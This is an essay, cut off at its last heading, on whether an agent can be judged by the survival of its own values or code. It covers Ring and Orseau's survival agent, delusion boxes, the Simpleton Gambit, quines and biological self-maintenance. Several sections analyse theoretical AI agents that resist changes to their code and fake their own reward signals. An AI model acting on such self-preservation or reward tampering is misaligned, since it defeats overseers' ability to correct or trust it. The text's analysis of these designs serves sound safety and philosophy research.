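# Whether an agent can be evaluated by the survival of its own framework, and the circularity of self-referential objectives

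## What it means to judge an agent by the survival of its own framework

In decision theory and artificial intelligence research, an agent is anything that chooses actions in response to what it has observed. People, firms, chess programs and robots are all agents in this sense. An agent's *framework* is the set of values and decision rules it uses to judge outcomes and choose actions. Observers usually judge an agent by something other than its framework, such as the games a chess program wins or the profits a firm makes. Under the *persistence criterion*, an agent instead succeeds if and only if its framework continues to exist. This has some appeal because any other standard seems to come from somebody else's values. It is also odd, because the framework is then both the standard and the thing being evaluated. How much harm this does depends on details that require a few more definitions.

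### Policies, utilities and fixed points

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, use a standard model in which agent and environment take turns. The agent acts, the environment returns a percept (whatever the agent observes), and the record of all actions and percepts so far is the history. A *policy* is a rule that says which action the agent takes after each possible history. A *utility function* gives each history a number, higher for better. Everitt and colleagues use numbers between 0 and 1 and add them up over time with a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1:

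$$u_1 + \gamma u_2 + \gamma^2 u_3 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, a utility of 1 at the third step adds 0.81 to the total. An agent rarely knows how its actions will turn out, so it uses *expected utility*, which it calculates by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding the products.

*Self-modification* is an action by which an agent changes its own later policy, utility function or code. Everitt and colleagues model it by splitting each action into one part that acts on the world and another that selects the policy or utility function for the next step. An agent that doesn't modify itself selects the one it already has. A Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer also counts as modifying itself, since it follows a different policy afterwards.

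A *fixed point* of a process is an input that the process returns unchanged. For example, −2 is a fixed point of halving a number and then subtracting 1, because half of −2 is −1, and subtracting 1 gives −2 again. A framework can be a fixed point of the process that takes an agent's current framework and returns the one the agent would choose by that framework's standards. An agent whose framework is a fixed point of this process has *reflective stability*, meaning that it does not prefer to change its framework when given the chance.

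### A lover of paintings with three options

Suppose agent A values only the preservation of paintings, so its utility is the number of paintings that survive. It can stay as it is or turn itself into either B, a trader that values sales, or C, which values only money. C pays for conservation because sponsorship is good for business. Neither A nor C sells any paintings.

| Option | What the agent values afterwards | Paintings that survive | Sales |
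|---|---|---|---|
| Stay A | Paintings | 10 | 0 |
| Become B | Sales | 3 | 12 |
| Become C | Money | 15 | 0 |

C is the best option by A's own standard, but the persistence criterion favors staying put, because only the first row still contains A's framework. B is the best option by B's standard. So A cannot both keep its framework and best achieve what that framework values. This conflict doesn't depend on any mistake by A, which can choose C knowing that C is indifferent to art.

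C will stop paying once sponsorship stops being good for business, so A might reasonably worry about becoming C. Let *p* be the probability that C keeps paying, and suppose that every painting perishes if it does not. Becoming C is then worth 15*p* expected paintings, which is more than the 10 from staying A only if *p* is above two thirds. Below that, A does best by staying A, and persistence and achievement again favour the same choice. They probably do in most realistic cases, since few replacements serve a goal that they do not share, and this makes the two easy to confuse.

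A could also care to some degree about remaining a lover of paintings. If that is worth *w* paintings to it, staying is worth 10 + *w*, and A stays whenever *w* is more than 5. Persistence is then one value among others, and A would give it up for enough paintings, whereas under the persistence criterion no number of paintings would be enough.

### Survival as a goal, as a means and as a test

Talk of an agent's "survival" can carry three different claims. One is that survival is the agent's goal. *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (2026) defines an agent of this kind as one whose policy maximises

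$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{1}[\text{alive}_t]\right],$$

the expected number of time steps at which it is alive, with later steps discounted. "Alive" needs care here. If A becomes C, the same machine may go on running without a break, alive by any ordinary count, with A's framework gone. The agent that Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describe, whose utility is 1 exactly while its current code matches its original code, is closer to the persistence criterion.

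Another claim is that survival is a means to other goals. If a reward *r* replaces "alive" in the formula, the agent will still tend to stay alive, because it needs to be around to collect the reward. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that a wide range of agents have this sort of reason to preserve themselves. They have a similar reason to preserve their final goals, since an agent that still has a goal is more likely to work for it. Bostrom considers keeping the goal more basic than keeping the body for software agents, which can copy themselves and switch bodies. But this is a prediction about what agents will tend to do, and Bostrom lists exceptions. An agent may change its goals so that others can trust its promises, because others have preferences about what it wants, or because it wants to become a different type of agent. It may also drop a part of its utility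 function if storing that part takes more resources than its likely usefulness justifies. A's move to C adds a case in which the replacement does the job better.

*Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* starts from the difficulty that these two kinds of agent can behave identically. They can do so as long as survival is useful for achieving other goals. Given the options in the table, though, the agent that values its own continuation chooses to survive, while the one that values paintings does not.

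The remaining claim is that a rational framework must approve of itself, as some theories of rational choice do when they recommend their own adoption. A fails this test and B passes it, but it would be strange to conclude that the trader's values are more rational. A's failure also depends on the options available. If C were removed, A would approve of itself with its values unchanged. Self-approval therefore depends on the situation as well as the framework, which makes it an unreliable test of the framework alone.

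Support for one of these claims is not support for the others. Even if most agents will guard their goals, that does not show whether an agent does well by guarding them.

### Agents inside their world, and standards from outside

An agent could ignore all this if nothing could change its framework. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes such an agent, Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees a screen and presses buttons, and because he is outside the game, he can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging. Emmy, by contrast, is playing real life. She is smaller than her environment, is made of the same stuff, and can change herself for better or worse. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, resembles Alexei in that it exists outside its environment and never has to reason about its own parts.

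Alexei's framework is therefore guaranteed to persist, but Emmy's is not. Any long plan of hers relies on decisions she will make later, and her present actions can change her later self just as they can change the rest of her environment. Demski and Garrabrant see "no deep difference" between building a successor that shares your goals and keeping your own goals the same over time. In both cases, Emmy has to evaluate a future framework using her present one.

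Measures of intelligence mostly avoid the problem by using a goal set from outside the agent. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". One of the earlier definitions they collect, by the psychologist R. J. Sternberg, leaves the goal to the individual by defining intelligence as skill in attaining whatever you want from life. In their own formal version, by contrast, the environment sends a reward signal with each observation, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Whoever specifies the environment therefore also specifies the goal. The measure combines the agent's expected total reward across environments, with weights that depend on each environment's complexity. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still includes Legg and Hutter's definition in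 its review of the field.

Such a measure is not circular, because the agent has no influence over what counts as reward. However, it may score the agent on something the agent does not care about, as when A is judged by sales and scores zero. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the criteria of success arise from the system itself. A classifier that learns from human labels does not evaluate itself and has no criteria of its own. The persistence criterion is an attempt to base the criteria of success on the system itself.

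Persistence can also serve as an outside standard. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues that people reason in a circle when they measure a species' success by things like technology, which general intelligence produces, and then credit the success to general intelligence. Klotz proposes measuring how long a lineage lasts instead. By that measure, horseshoe crabs are more successful than *Homo sapiens*. They have lasted more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as the roughly 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens*.

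The crab is not its own judge here, because a biologist does the judging and what persists is a lineage, not a set of values. But the measure is less neutral than it looks, because counting years favours whatever lasts, much as counting inventions favours inventors. Klotz observes that a species that valued persistence would rank biological strategies very differently from the way people do, and presumably its ranking would be similar to Klotz's. Klotz grants that the choice of measure is not value-free, and that geographic range, biomass and ecological impact are possible alternatives.

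### Two kinds of circularity

Calling a standard "circular" can mean two things. *Definitional circularity* occurs when a definition uses the thing it defines, so that it may pick out nothing, or more than one thing. This is often harmless. *When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?* defines *x* as *y* − 1 and *y* as *x*/2, and only *x* = −2 and *y* = −1 satisfy both definitions. (Substituting one into the other gives the halving process above, with its single fixed point.) If the second definition is *y* = *x* + 1 instead, the two are equivalent and *x* can be any number.

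The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a circular definition that settles some cases and not others. A thing is G if it is Socrates, or if it is Plato and is G, or if it is Aristotle and is not G. If someone guesses which things are G, applies the definition, and then reapplies it to each result, Socrates is G after every step, whatever the guess. Plato keeps the status he was first given, since the definition makes him G exactly when he is already assumed to be, while Aristotle's status changes at every step because each assumption about him leads to its opposite.

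Self-approval can reproduce the trouble with Plato and with Aristotle. Suppose framework S approves of exactly those frameworks that approve of themselves. This doesn't determine whether S approves of itself, because either answer is consistent. Now suppose framework N approves of exactly those frameworks that do not approve of themselves. Then N approves of itself if and only if it does not, so no such framework can exist.

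An agent that values only the persistence of its own framework has nothing definite to preserve until something else settles what the framework contains. This is easily fixed by writing the framework as code and defining success as the later code being identical. Comparing the two strings then decides every case.

*Justificatory circularity* remains after that repair. The objective is now well defined, but its only support comes from itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* cites Thomas Reid's comparison with asking a man whether he is honest, since an honest man and a liar would give the same answer. The philosopher William Alston was more lenient, holding that if eyesight is in fact reliable, a record of its successes can justify trust in it, even though the checking relied on eyesight. But the same holds for crystal-ball gazing, so such a check does not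 help anyone tell trustworthy sources from the rest.

A construction by Everitt and colleagues illustrates the same point about agents. For any policy, however foolish, we can define a utility function that equals 1 when the latest action is the one the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. The policy is optimal by that standard, at least if the agent cannot modify itself. Since any policy can be optimal by some standard, meeting its own standard does little to distinguish an agent from others.

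This check is not quite as empty as Reid's question, though. It can come out negative, as it does when A, judged by A, loses to C, so it carries some information. This is probably the best argument for treating self-approval as a minimum requirement. The check is weaker after the fact. If A had become B, it would judge the change by B's framework, count 12 sales against none, and approve. Only the A that stayed would find fault with its decision.

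### Frameworks that the criterion cannot rank

The simplest objection to the persistence criterion is that every framework that lasts passes it. Suppose agent A's framework lasts forever in one world and agent B's lasts forever in another, and each agent receives a reward of 1 for every step at which its framework is intact. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, both totals are 10, though one agent preserves paintings and the other sells them. The criterion can rank frameworks that end, since one that lasts only five steps totals about 4.1, but it can't rank those that last forever.

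*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) raises a related difficulty with a suggestion by Orseau and Ring for cellular automata, which are simulated worlds made of cells that change by fixed rules. The suggestion is to pick a "heart" pattern and define a utility of 1 for as long as the pattern exists. If the task is to find the rules that keep the heart in existence longest, the trivial answer is a set of rules under which no cell ever changes.

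A defender of the criterion could rank lasting frameworks by how much disturbance each would withstand. B might survive a collapse in the art market that would make A give up on paintings, or the other way round. The resulting ranking measures only toughness. Someone also has to choose and weight the disturbances, much as Legg and Hutter weight their environments, and that choice is a standard from outside the framework.

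## An agent rewarded for keeping its own code unchanged

The survival agent that Ring and Orseau describe applies the persistence criterion to code. In symbols, its utility is

$$u_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_t = c_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $c_0$ is its original code and $c_t$ is its code at step $t$. The agent adds up this utility over a fixed number of future steps, its horizon, and weights them all equally. With a horizon of 100 steps, it chooses whatever gives the largest expected number of steps, out of the next 100, at which its code is intact.

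The agent always compares its current code with the original, $c_0$. If it compared each version only with the one before, it could replace its code completely, lose one step's utility, and then collect full utility for preserving the replacement. Comparing with $c_0$ prevents this, but it is strict in other ways. Deleting a comment that never affects behaviour loses the agent as much utility as deleting everything. This is one way to decide what counts as the same framework, but not an obvious one. However, an agent whose code vanishes for one step and then returns loses only that step's utility.

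### How the agent works

Ring and Orseau start from AIXI. An agent of this type does not know what world it is in, so it considers every program that could be generating its observations and gives each one a weight in advance. In AIXI, the weight halves with every extra bit of program length, so simple worlds start out more likely. The agent drops the programs that its experience contradicts and picks the action with the highest expected utility across the rest. No computer could do this, but Ring and Orseau want to know how agents behave at the theoretical limit, and only an uncomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy.

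Ring and Orseau depart from AIXI by placing the agent's code inside the environment, which can read it and overwrite it. At each step the agent puts out an ordinary action, instructions for a "delusion box", and the code it wants to run next. The environment returns an observation and the code that will actually run next, which may be different. When the agent considers an action that would change its code, it predicts what the new code would do and scores the results with its present utility function. (An agent that scored them with the new one, which Everitt and colleagues call hedonistic, might well welcome the change.)

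The agent is still not fully part of its world. A separate, infinitely fast computer runs whatever agent code is stored in the environment, so the agent can lose its code but never the computer that runs it. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) had the environment do the agent's computing as well.

The *delusion box* is any mechanism that lets the agent alter its observations before they reach it, as if a robot could play recordings to its own camera. The box initially passes everything through unchanged. It does not affect the report of the agent's current code. If it did, an agent that judged its survival by that report could earn full utility by setting the box to display $c_0$, whatever happened to the real code.

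### Code that contains its own description

The survival agent's utility function mentions $c_0$, and that utility function is itself part of $c_0$. This looks like an infinite regress, because a text can't contain a complete copy of itself with anything left over. But a text can contain instructions for producing itself. Here is an example in English:

> Write the following, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write the following, then write it again in quotation marks:"

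Anyone who follows the instruction ends up with the sentence they started from. It works because the words in quotation marks serve twice, once as words to write plainly and once as words to quote. Programs that print their own source code are known as *quines*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, and in Python one fits on a line:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The part in quotation marks is a template, and the last command prints the template with a quoted copy of itself in place of `%r`. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) points out that John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine has the same structure. The machine follows a blueprint to build a new machine, and also copies the blueprint without interpreting it.

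Kleene's second recursion theorem, named after the logician Stephen Kleene, is the general result. Take any computable procedure $f$ that turns every program into a program. Then some program $e$ behaves exactly as $f(e)$ does:

$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)},$$

where $\varphi_e$ is the function that $e$ computes. The proof is short. For any program $u$, let $d(u)$ be the program that runs $u$ on $u$'s own text and then runs whatever program comes out. Let $v$ be the program that turns any $u$ into $f(d(u))$, and let $e$ be $d(v)$. Running $e$ then means running $v$ on its own text, which gives $f(d(v))$, and running the result. Since $d(v)$ is $e$, this is the same as running $f(e)$.

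To construct a survival agent, let $f(x)$ be an agent that receives utility 1 whenever its current code is $x$. By the theorem, there is then a program $e$ that works to keep its own code as $e$. The construction only manipulates text, so it also works for code that needs Ring and Orseau's impossible computer to run. Their agent could also do without this construction, because its observations include its code and it could store the first version it sees.

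The objective is therefore well defined, but so is the corresponding objective for every other program. For any program $p$, whatever it does, a utility of 1 whenever the current code is $p$ defines a "keep $p$" objective. There are also infinitely many possible agents that aim to keep their own code. Agents with horizons of 100 and 101 steps, for example, have different code, and each assigns zero utility to the other's survival. A survival agent could also carry a list of paintings in a part of its code that never runs, and it would protect the list as carefully as the rest. Self-reference makes all of these objectives possible but gives no reason to prefer any of them, so whoever writes the program has to choose $c_0$.

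Self-reference causes more trouble when an agent has to reason about its successors. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, warn that a mechanism for such reasoning can be too powerful, leading to inconsistencies and obviously bad self-modifications, or too weak for the agent to approve obviously good ones. The survival agent avoids much of this trouble because its utility depends on whether two strings match, not on whether a successor is trustworthy.

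### Self-modification and knowledge of one's own code

Zhang and colleagues, who study whether language models could keep improving themselves, prove that a finite program capable of *complete directed self-modification* can also produce its own complete source code. A program has this capability if it can write any content into any region of its source, leave the rest unchanged, and still be able to do so afterwards. The theorem assumes that the program is self-contained, meaning that nobody gives it its own source. It also assumes that the changes are directed, meaning that the program computes each edit itself, which excludes random damage and other people's edits. The program may still receive rewards from outside.

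The proof considers an edit that changes nothing. To make this edit, the program must produce an exact copy of itself, so it must be able to write out all of its source. The program can't contain a literal copy of its whole source, so it must store a description and expand it, as a quine does. Zhang and colleagues also prove a converse, that a program built this way can reach any source code in a finite number of steps.

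The argument assumes that self-modification means writing out a whole successor. A program that could overwrite single characters in place would make the empty edit by doing nothing, without needing access to the rest of its code. The definition also can't cover every edit, since a program that overwrites itself with zeros won't edit anything afterwards. The theorem doesn't apply to Ring and Orseau's agent, because the environment supplies the agent's code at every step.

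A program that can rewrite all of its source can also rewrite the part that forbids rewriting. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a rule can be unbreakable only if something outside the program enforces it. A survival agent that could rewrite all of its source would keep its code only because it evaluates every change as a loss. If it misjudged what an edit would do, it could remove that evaluation along with everything else.

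### Why the agent may stop exploring

A survival agent has some reason to explore, since understanding its world helps it avoid dangers. But Ring and Orseau argue that in some environments it will stop exploring (Statement 5). Their example has two actions. Action 1 is harmless. If the agent takes action 0, the environment deletes its code for one step and then restores it, so the agent loses one unit of utility. Once the agent is confident enough that its world works this way, it never tries action 0 again. If action 0 later becomes harmless, or even necessary for survival, the agent won't find out.

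With a horizon of 100 steps, trying action 0 could gain the agent at most about 100 steps of survival, but it usually loses the agent 1. The agent therefore has no reason to try it once it puts the chance of such a gain below about 1 in 100.

Ring and Orseau prove this with a technique that Orseau had already used for AIXI, so the weakness is not peculiar to agents that value survival. The survival agent differs in how it can be punished. Although its goal is entirely about itself, anyone who can briefly delete its code can train it, much as one trains a dog, without changing its utility function.

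### An offer to become a simpleton

The companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), lets the environment read the agent's code but not write to it, so only the agent can change itself. It examines how several kinds of agent would respond to the Simpleton Gambit. In the version in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (2011), edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, a famous scientist whom you trust completely offers you an operation that will make you your choice of forever happy, all-knowing or immortal, but also as intelligent as a stone.

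The survival agent would refuse all three. Even immortality is worth nothing to it, because the immortal simpleton would not be running $c_0$. A reward-seeking agent, whose utility is a reward from the environment, might accept. *Simpleton Gambit*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, explains that a utility maximiser will accept if the operation offers more reward than anything else could. If the agent is mistaken about the offer, it does very badly, because it can no longer act. Suppose that a genuine operation gives a reward of 1 per step, a fake one gives 0, and the agent expects 0.5 per step if it stays as it is. Then it accepts whenever it thinks the offer is more likely genuine than not.

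This agent clearly does not care about keeping its code. With a delusion box, though, it can get the maximum reward without the operation, and it then has something to lose by becoming a simpleton.

### When the reward-seeking agent uses the box

The reward is part of what the agent observes, so the agent can set the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Ring and Orseau first consider an agent that cannot lose its code and is not sure that there is a box. Let $P$ be the probability that there is one, and let $r$ be the expected reward per step without using it. Trying to use the box is worth at least $P$, since it yields 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most $r$ if the box exists and at most 1 if it does not. The agent will therefore use the box once

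$$P > P r + (1 - P), \quad \text{that is, once} \quad P > \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

At $r = 0.5$, the threshold for $P$ is 2/3. If $P$ is 0.7, using the box is worth at least 0.7 and not using it is worth at most 0.65. If the agent already expects a reward of 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.91.

The agent must have switched by this point, but it may switch earlier, because the calculation assumes that a world without a box would give the maximum reward to an agent that doesn't try to use one. If the agent instead expected 0.5 whether or not there was a box, it would switch once $P$ passed one half. Ring and Orseau also assume, without proof, that the agent has explored enough for $P$ to get as high as necessary. This may not hold, because such agents can stop exploring.

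### When seeking reward amounts to seeking survival

Ring and Orseau claim in Statement 6 that, under certain conditions, the optimal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent. The agent can now lose its code, but only by turning into a simpleton that always takes the same action and always sets the box to show 0. It still receives true information about the world while the box is faking its reward, and, being optimal, it already knows how its environment works.

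The argument then goes in both directions. If the original code is running, it sets the box to 1, so the reward is 1. If the reward is 1, the original code must have been running, because the simpleton would have set the box to 0. Reward and survival therefore coincide at every step, and two agents with the same utilities and the same horizon choose the same actions. (Ring and Orseau define survival by the current code but use the previous step's code in this argument. The slip probably matters only for threats at the very end of the horizon.)

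Most of the work is done by the restriction to two programs, as a third one shows:

| Code that runs | Reward per step | Survival agent's utility per step |
|---|---|---|
| The original, which sets the box to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The simpleton, which sets the box to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A short program that always sets the box to 1 | 1 | 0 |

In a safe world, the reward-seeking agent would be indifferent to becoming the short program, while the survival agent would resist. In a dangerous world, the reward-seeking agent would probably prefer to stay intelligent so it could deal with threats to the box, but it could still accept a cleverer replacement that the survival agent would refuse.

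Ring and Orseau nevertheless conclude more broadly that real reward-seeking agents with access to a delusion box can behave precisely like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". They also expect agents that must learn about their environment to end up behaving the same way. Neither claim follows from the special case, and Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" because most of them are not full proofs. It seems safer to conclude only that once the box supplies reward without effort, the agent has little left to work for except keeping the box running, and will guard its code as far as that helps.

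Other agents have this incentive to different degrees. Ring and Orseau describe a goal-seeking agent whose goal is a particular pattern of observations, with a value that halves with each step of delay. If it needs 10 steps to reach the goal but only 4 to fake the observations, it will use the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{4-10}$, or 1 in 64. But faking its observations hides the real world, including any threats to its code. It may therefore make itself safe first, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, or it may pursue the goal without the box. An agent that seeks correct predictions has a similar problem, because using the box to make its observations perfectly predictable also prevents it from seeing threats.

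The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, whose goal is to make observations that rule out as many possible worlds as it can. The box only returns what the agent has programmed it to return, so the agent learns nothing from it about the outside world. Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent is therefore the most suitable design for a general AI. It still has to protect its code to choose its actions intelligently, but surviving for a long time without learning anything would be a failure by its own standard.

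## Self-maintenance as the standard of success in living things

The survival agent tries to survive because Ring and Orseau gave it a utility function that rewards survival. Nobody gave a bacterium a utility function, yet biologists say that its parts work well or badly and that some conditions are good for it. One explanation is that an organism's standards come from its own upkeep, so whatever keeps it going counts as success. Something close to the persistence criterion would then apply to living things without a programmer having chosen it.

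### From self-production to better and worse

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for "self-making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components, including the boundary between itself and its surroundings. In a cell, metabolism makes the membrane, and the membrane keeps in the chemicals that metabolism needs. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than its own components. The molecules in a cell come and go, but their organisation has to survive.

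Autopoiesis alone doesn't distinguish a healthy organism from a sick one. A starving cell still produces itself, so it meets the definition as fully as a well-fed cell until it dies. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, therefore adds *adaptivity*, the ability to monitor whether conditions are improving or deteriorating and to regulate self-production accordingly. Thompson (2011) agrees that an organism needs adaptivity as well as autopoiesis to have purposes and norms.

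Thompson's example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Many bacteria swim in a straight line for a moment, tumble, and set off in a random new direction. They tumble less often when the sugar concentration is rising, which on average carries them up the gradient. The sugar fuels the metabolism that builds the bacterium's sensors and propellers. On this view, more sugar is better for the bacterium because sugar helps it maintain itself, regardless of what an observer might prefer. Barandiaran and Egbert (2014), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following*, observe that we can describe a bacterium as failing to climb a sugar gradient, whereas a planet can't fail at anything.

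Bacteria also swim towards some chemicals that they cannot digest. The swimming mechanism works as before, but the bacterium spends energy and gets no food, so by the standard of upkeep it has made a mistake. This supports the view, because we can use upkeep to judge some of what a bacterium does as mistaken, whereas we can always invent a utility function that makes whatever an agent does optimal.

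It is less clear whether self-maintenance sets any standard beyond survival. Barrett describes the original framework as purely proscriptive: it rules out whatever would destroy the organism and leaves the rest open. Later writers, including Varela, attributed purposes and values to organisms, but Barrett argues that they left it unclear whether this went beyond the original framework. If it did not, two sugar levels that both keep a bacterium alive are equally good for it.

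### What a heart is supposed to do

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, apply the idea to the parts of organisms. They want to explain how a statement about function, such as "the heart's function is to pump blood", can both help explain why there are hearts and imply that a heart that doesn't pump has something wrong with it.

The most popular theory explains functions through natural selection. On this view, the heart's function is to pump because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts survive and reproduce. Mossio and colleagues object that a part's function then depends entirely on its history, so we learn nothing from it about what the part does for the body now. Other theories identify a function with a part's present contribution to some capacity of the whole, but they don't easily separate functions from lucky side effects.

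On the *organisational account*, a part has a function if and only if three conditions hold:

- The part contributes to maintaining the organisation of a system.
- That organisation helps to produce and maintain the part.
- The system produces several distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart meets all three conditions. It circulates the blood that keeps the body alive, the body builds and repairs the heart, and the body makes many other organs with different jobs. Oxygen meets the first condition but not the second, because the body doesn't make it, so oxygen is useful to the body but has no function in it. A heart that can no longer pump properly is dysfunctional because it meets the second condition but not the first.

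The third condition is meant to exclude things like candle flames. A flame vaporises wax, draws in oxygen and keeps the temperature high enough for burning, so it maintains the conditions for its own existence. But it does this as a single structure, and its parts have no functions. Mossio and colleagues nevertheless hold that the flame as a whole has a norm, since it must behave in a certain way or cease to exist. They write that in any such system "the activity of the system becomes its own norm".

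### A causal loop that runs forward in time

The organisational account avoids definitional circularity, even though it says that the heart ought to maintain the body that maintains the heart. Its three conditions mention only causes and effects, and none of them uses the word "function". A physiologist could test the first two by stopping a heart to see whether the body dies, and by starving a body to see whether the heart wastes away. The results don't depend on what anyone already assumes hearts are for. In the circular definition of G, by contrast, Plato was G only if someone had already assumed that he was.

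The loop also doesn't require an effect to precede its cause. Mossio and Saborido (2016), in *Functions, organization and etiology*, describe a heart that helps maintain the lungs, which later help maintain the heart. These events form a chain in physical time, and become a circle only when we count the earlier and later hearts as the same heart and ignore when each event happened. Mossio and Saborido accept that there are no circular regimes in physical time.

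Whether there is a loop therefore depends on what counts as the same thing continuing. This is easy to settle for a heart over a minute, but harder when the system changes a lot. A person who goes blind finds new ways to eat and get around, and Mossio and colleagues count this as the same person maintaining themselves in a different way. This standard is far more lenient than the survival agent's test, which the agent would fail if a single character were altered. But a lenient standard still needs a limit, and Mossio and colleagues grant that the line between basic and more complex ways of staying alive depends on how we define the class of systems and its environment.

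The word "must" needs similar care. A heart must pump if the body is to stay alive, just as a flame must melt wax if it is to keep burning. Neither statement implies that the body or the flame ought to continue, and blowing out a candle violates no norm that matters. Saborido and Moreno, writing about health and disease, make the stronger claim that life itself implies norms that "instantiate objective values". The causal loop doesn't establish this, because it explains why the organism still exists without giving a reason why it should.

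### The bee's sting and the next generation

A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, because its barbed sting stays in the skin and tears away part of its body. The sting surely has a function, but using it destroys both the sting and the bee. Reproduction raises the same difficulty. Semen does nothing to maintain the male that produces it, and the offspring that it helps to create did not produce it. The outcome in each case depends on which system we consider:

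| Trait | System | Does the trait help maintain the system? | Does the system produce the trait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sting | Worker bee | No | Yes |
| Sting | Colony | Yes | Yes |
| Semen | Father | No | Yes |
| Semen | Offspring | Yes | No |
| Semen | Father and offspring together | Yes | Yes |

Mossio and colleagues first suggested that such traits serve larger systems to which organisms belong, but admitted that no theory of these systems existed yet. The philosopher Craig Delancey had already objected to a similar proposal, arguing that a species has no clear boundary or stable form and so is hardly the same kind of system as an organism. Delancey preferred two separate definitions, one for traits that sustain their bearer and one for traits that produce new instances of themselves elsewhere.

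Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, try to keep a single definition of function. They point out that an organism replaces its matter and changes its form throughout its life, but we treat its stages as one self-maintaining organisation because each passes its organisation on to the next through a material connection. A parent does the same for its offspring, since part of the parent's body becomes part of the offspring's. Parent and offspring therefore form one organisation that outlasts either of them, and semen helps to maintain it. This argument doesn't quite cover the bee, since workers rarely have offspring, but a defender could treat the colony as the system.

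Artiga and Martínez, in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, reply that this turns the account into the kind of historical theory it was meant to replace. On their reading, a donkey's semen has its function because earlier semen helped donkeys reproduce, which explains why there is semen now. They also extend the problem to behaviour, such as the calls greylag geese make that stop their young from trying to fly too early, which help the young without helping the parent.

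Mossio and Saborido answer that Artiga and Martínez have confused the larger organisation with a lineage, which is a sequence of parents and offspring. The larger organisation is a pattern of mutual dependence that we describe without reference to time, and that description includes no parents or offspring, only one organisation that maintains itself.

This may answer the charge about history, but it makes the standard depend more on the observer. If the system is the father alone, his death ends it, but if the system includes his offspring, it may survive him. Saborido and colleagues call this choice a question of "zooming" and say that it depends on what we want to explain. Yet they also call the resulting norms intrinsic, arguing that no external observer imposes them. Perhaps nobody imposes the norms once we have picked a system, but someone has to pick it, and that choice determines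 whether the dying bee succeeds or fails.

### Panic attacks that keep themselves going

Many things sustain themselves without seeming to have functions. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a laboratory hose that leaks a noxious gas and knocks out every scientist who tries to fix it. The leak persists because it knocks people out, but knocking people out isn't its function. The organisational account can exclude the hose because it doesn't have several parts that maintain one another. In *Against Organizational Functions*, Garson (2017) offers panic disorder as a case that the account cannot exclude.

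Someone feels light-headed during a yoga posture, mistakes this for a heart attack and panics. Afterwards they watch their body more closely, so they notice more sensations that could set off another attack. They also avoid the posture, so they never learn that it was harmless. Vigilance, false beliefs and the attacks each sustain the disorder in a different way, and the disorder sustains them. The three conditions seem to hold, but doctors don't think that panic attacks have the function of making people vigilant.

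A defender could count only contributions to the survival of the whole organism. Garson replies that this abandons the generality of the account, which its proponents have suggested could extend even to ecosystems. A defender could also say that vigilance has a function for the disorder, though not for the patient. Garson accepts that parts of tumours can have functions that harm the person, but denies that contributing to its own persistence is enough to show that something has a function.

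I think the more serious problem arises if the defender accepts that reply, because norms then become very easy to come by. Therapy that cures the patient is a failure by the disorder's standard and a success by the patient's. Self-maintenance supplies both standards but no way to choose between them, much as the persistence criterion could not rank frameworks that all last.

Peter McLaughlin tries to avoid the problem by adding that a function must benefit a system that has a good of its own. He holds that an organism's characteristic activity is to reproduce itself, so whatever is good for that activity is good for the organism. Garson objects that McLaughlin never properly explains what it is to have a good, and doubts that anyone could do so in purely factual terms. In moving from activity to benefit, McLaughlin also assumes that an organism's continuation is good for it, which was the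 point at issue.

### What lasts and what is better

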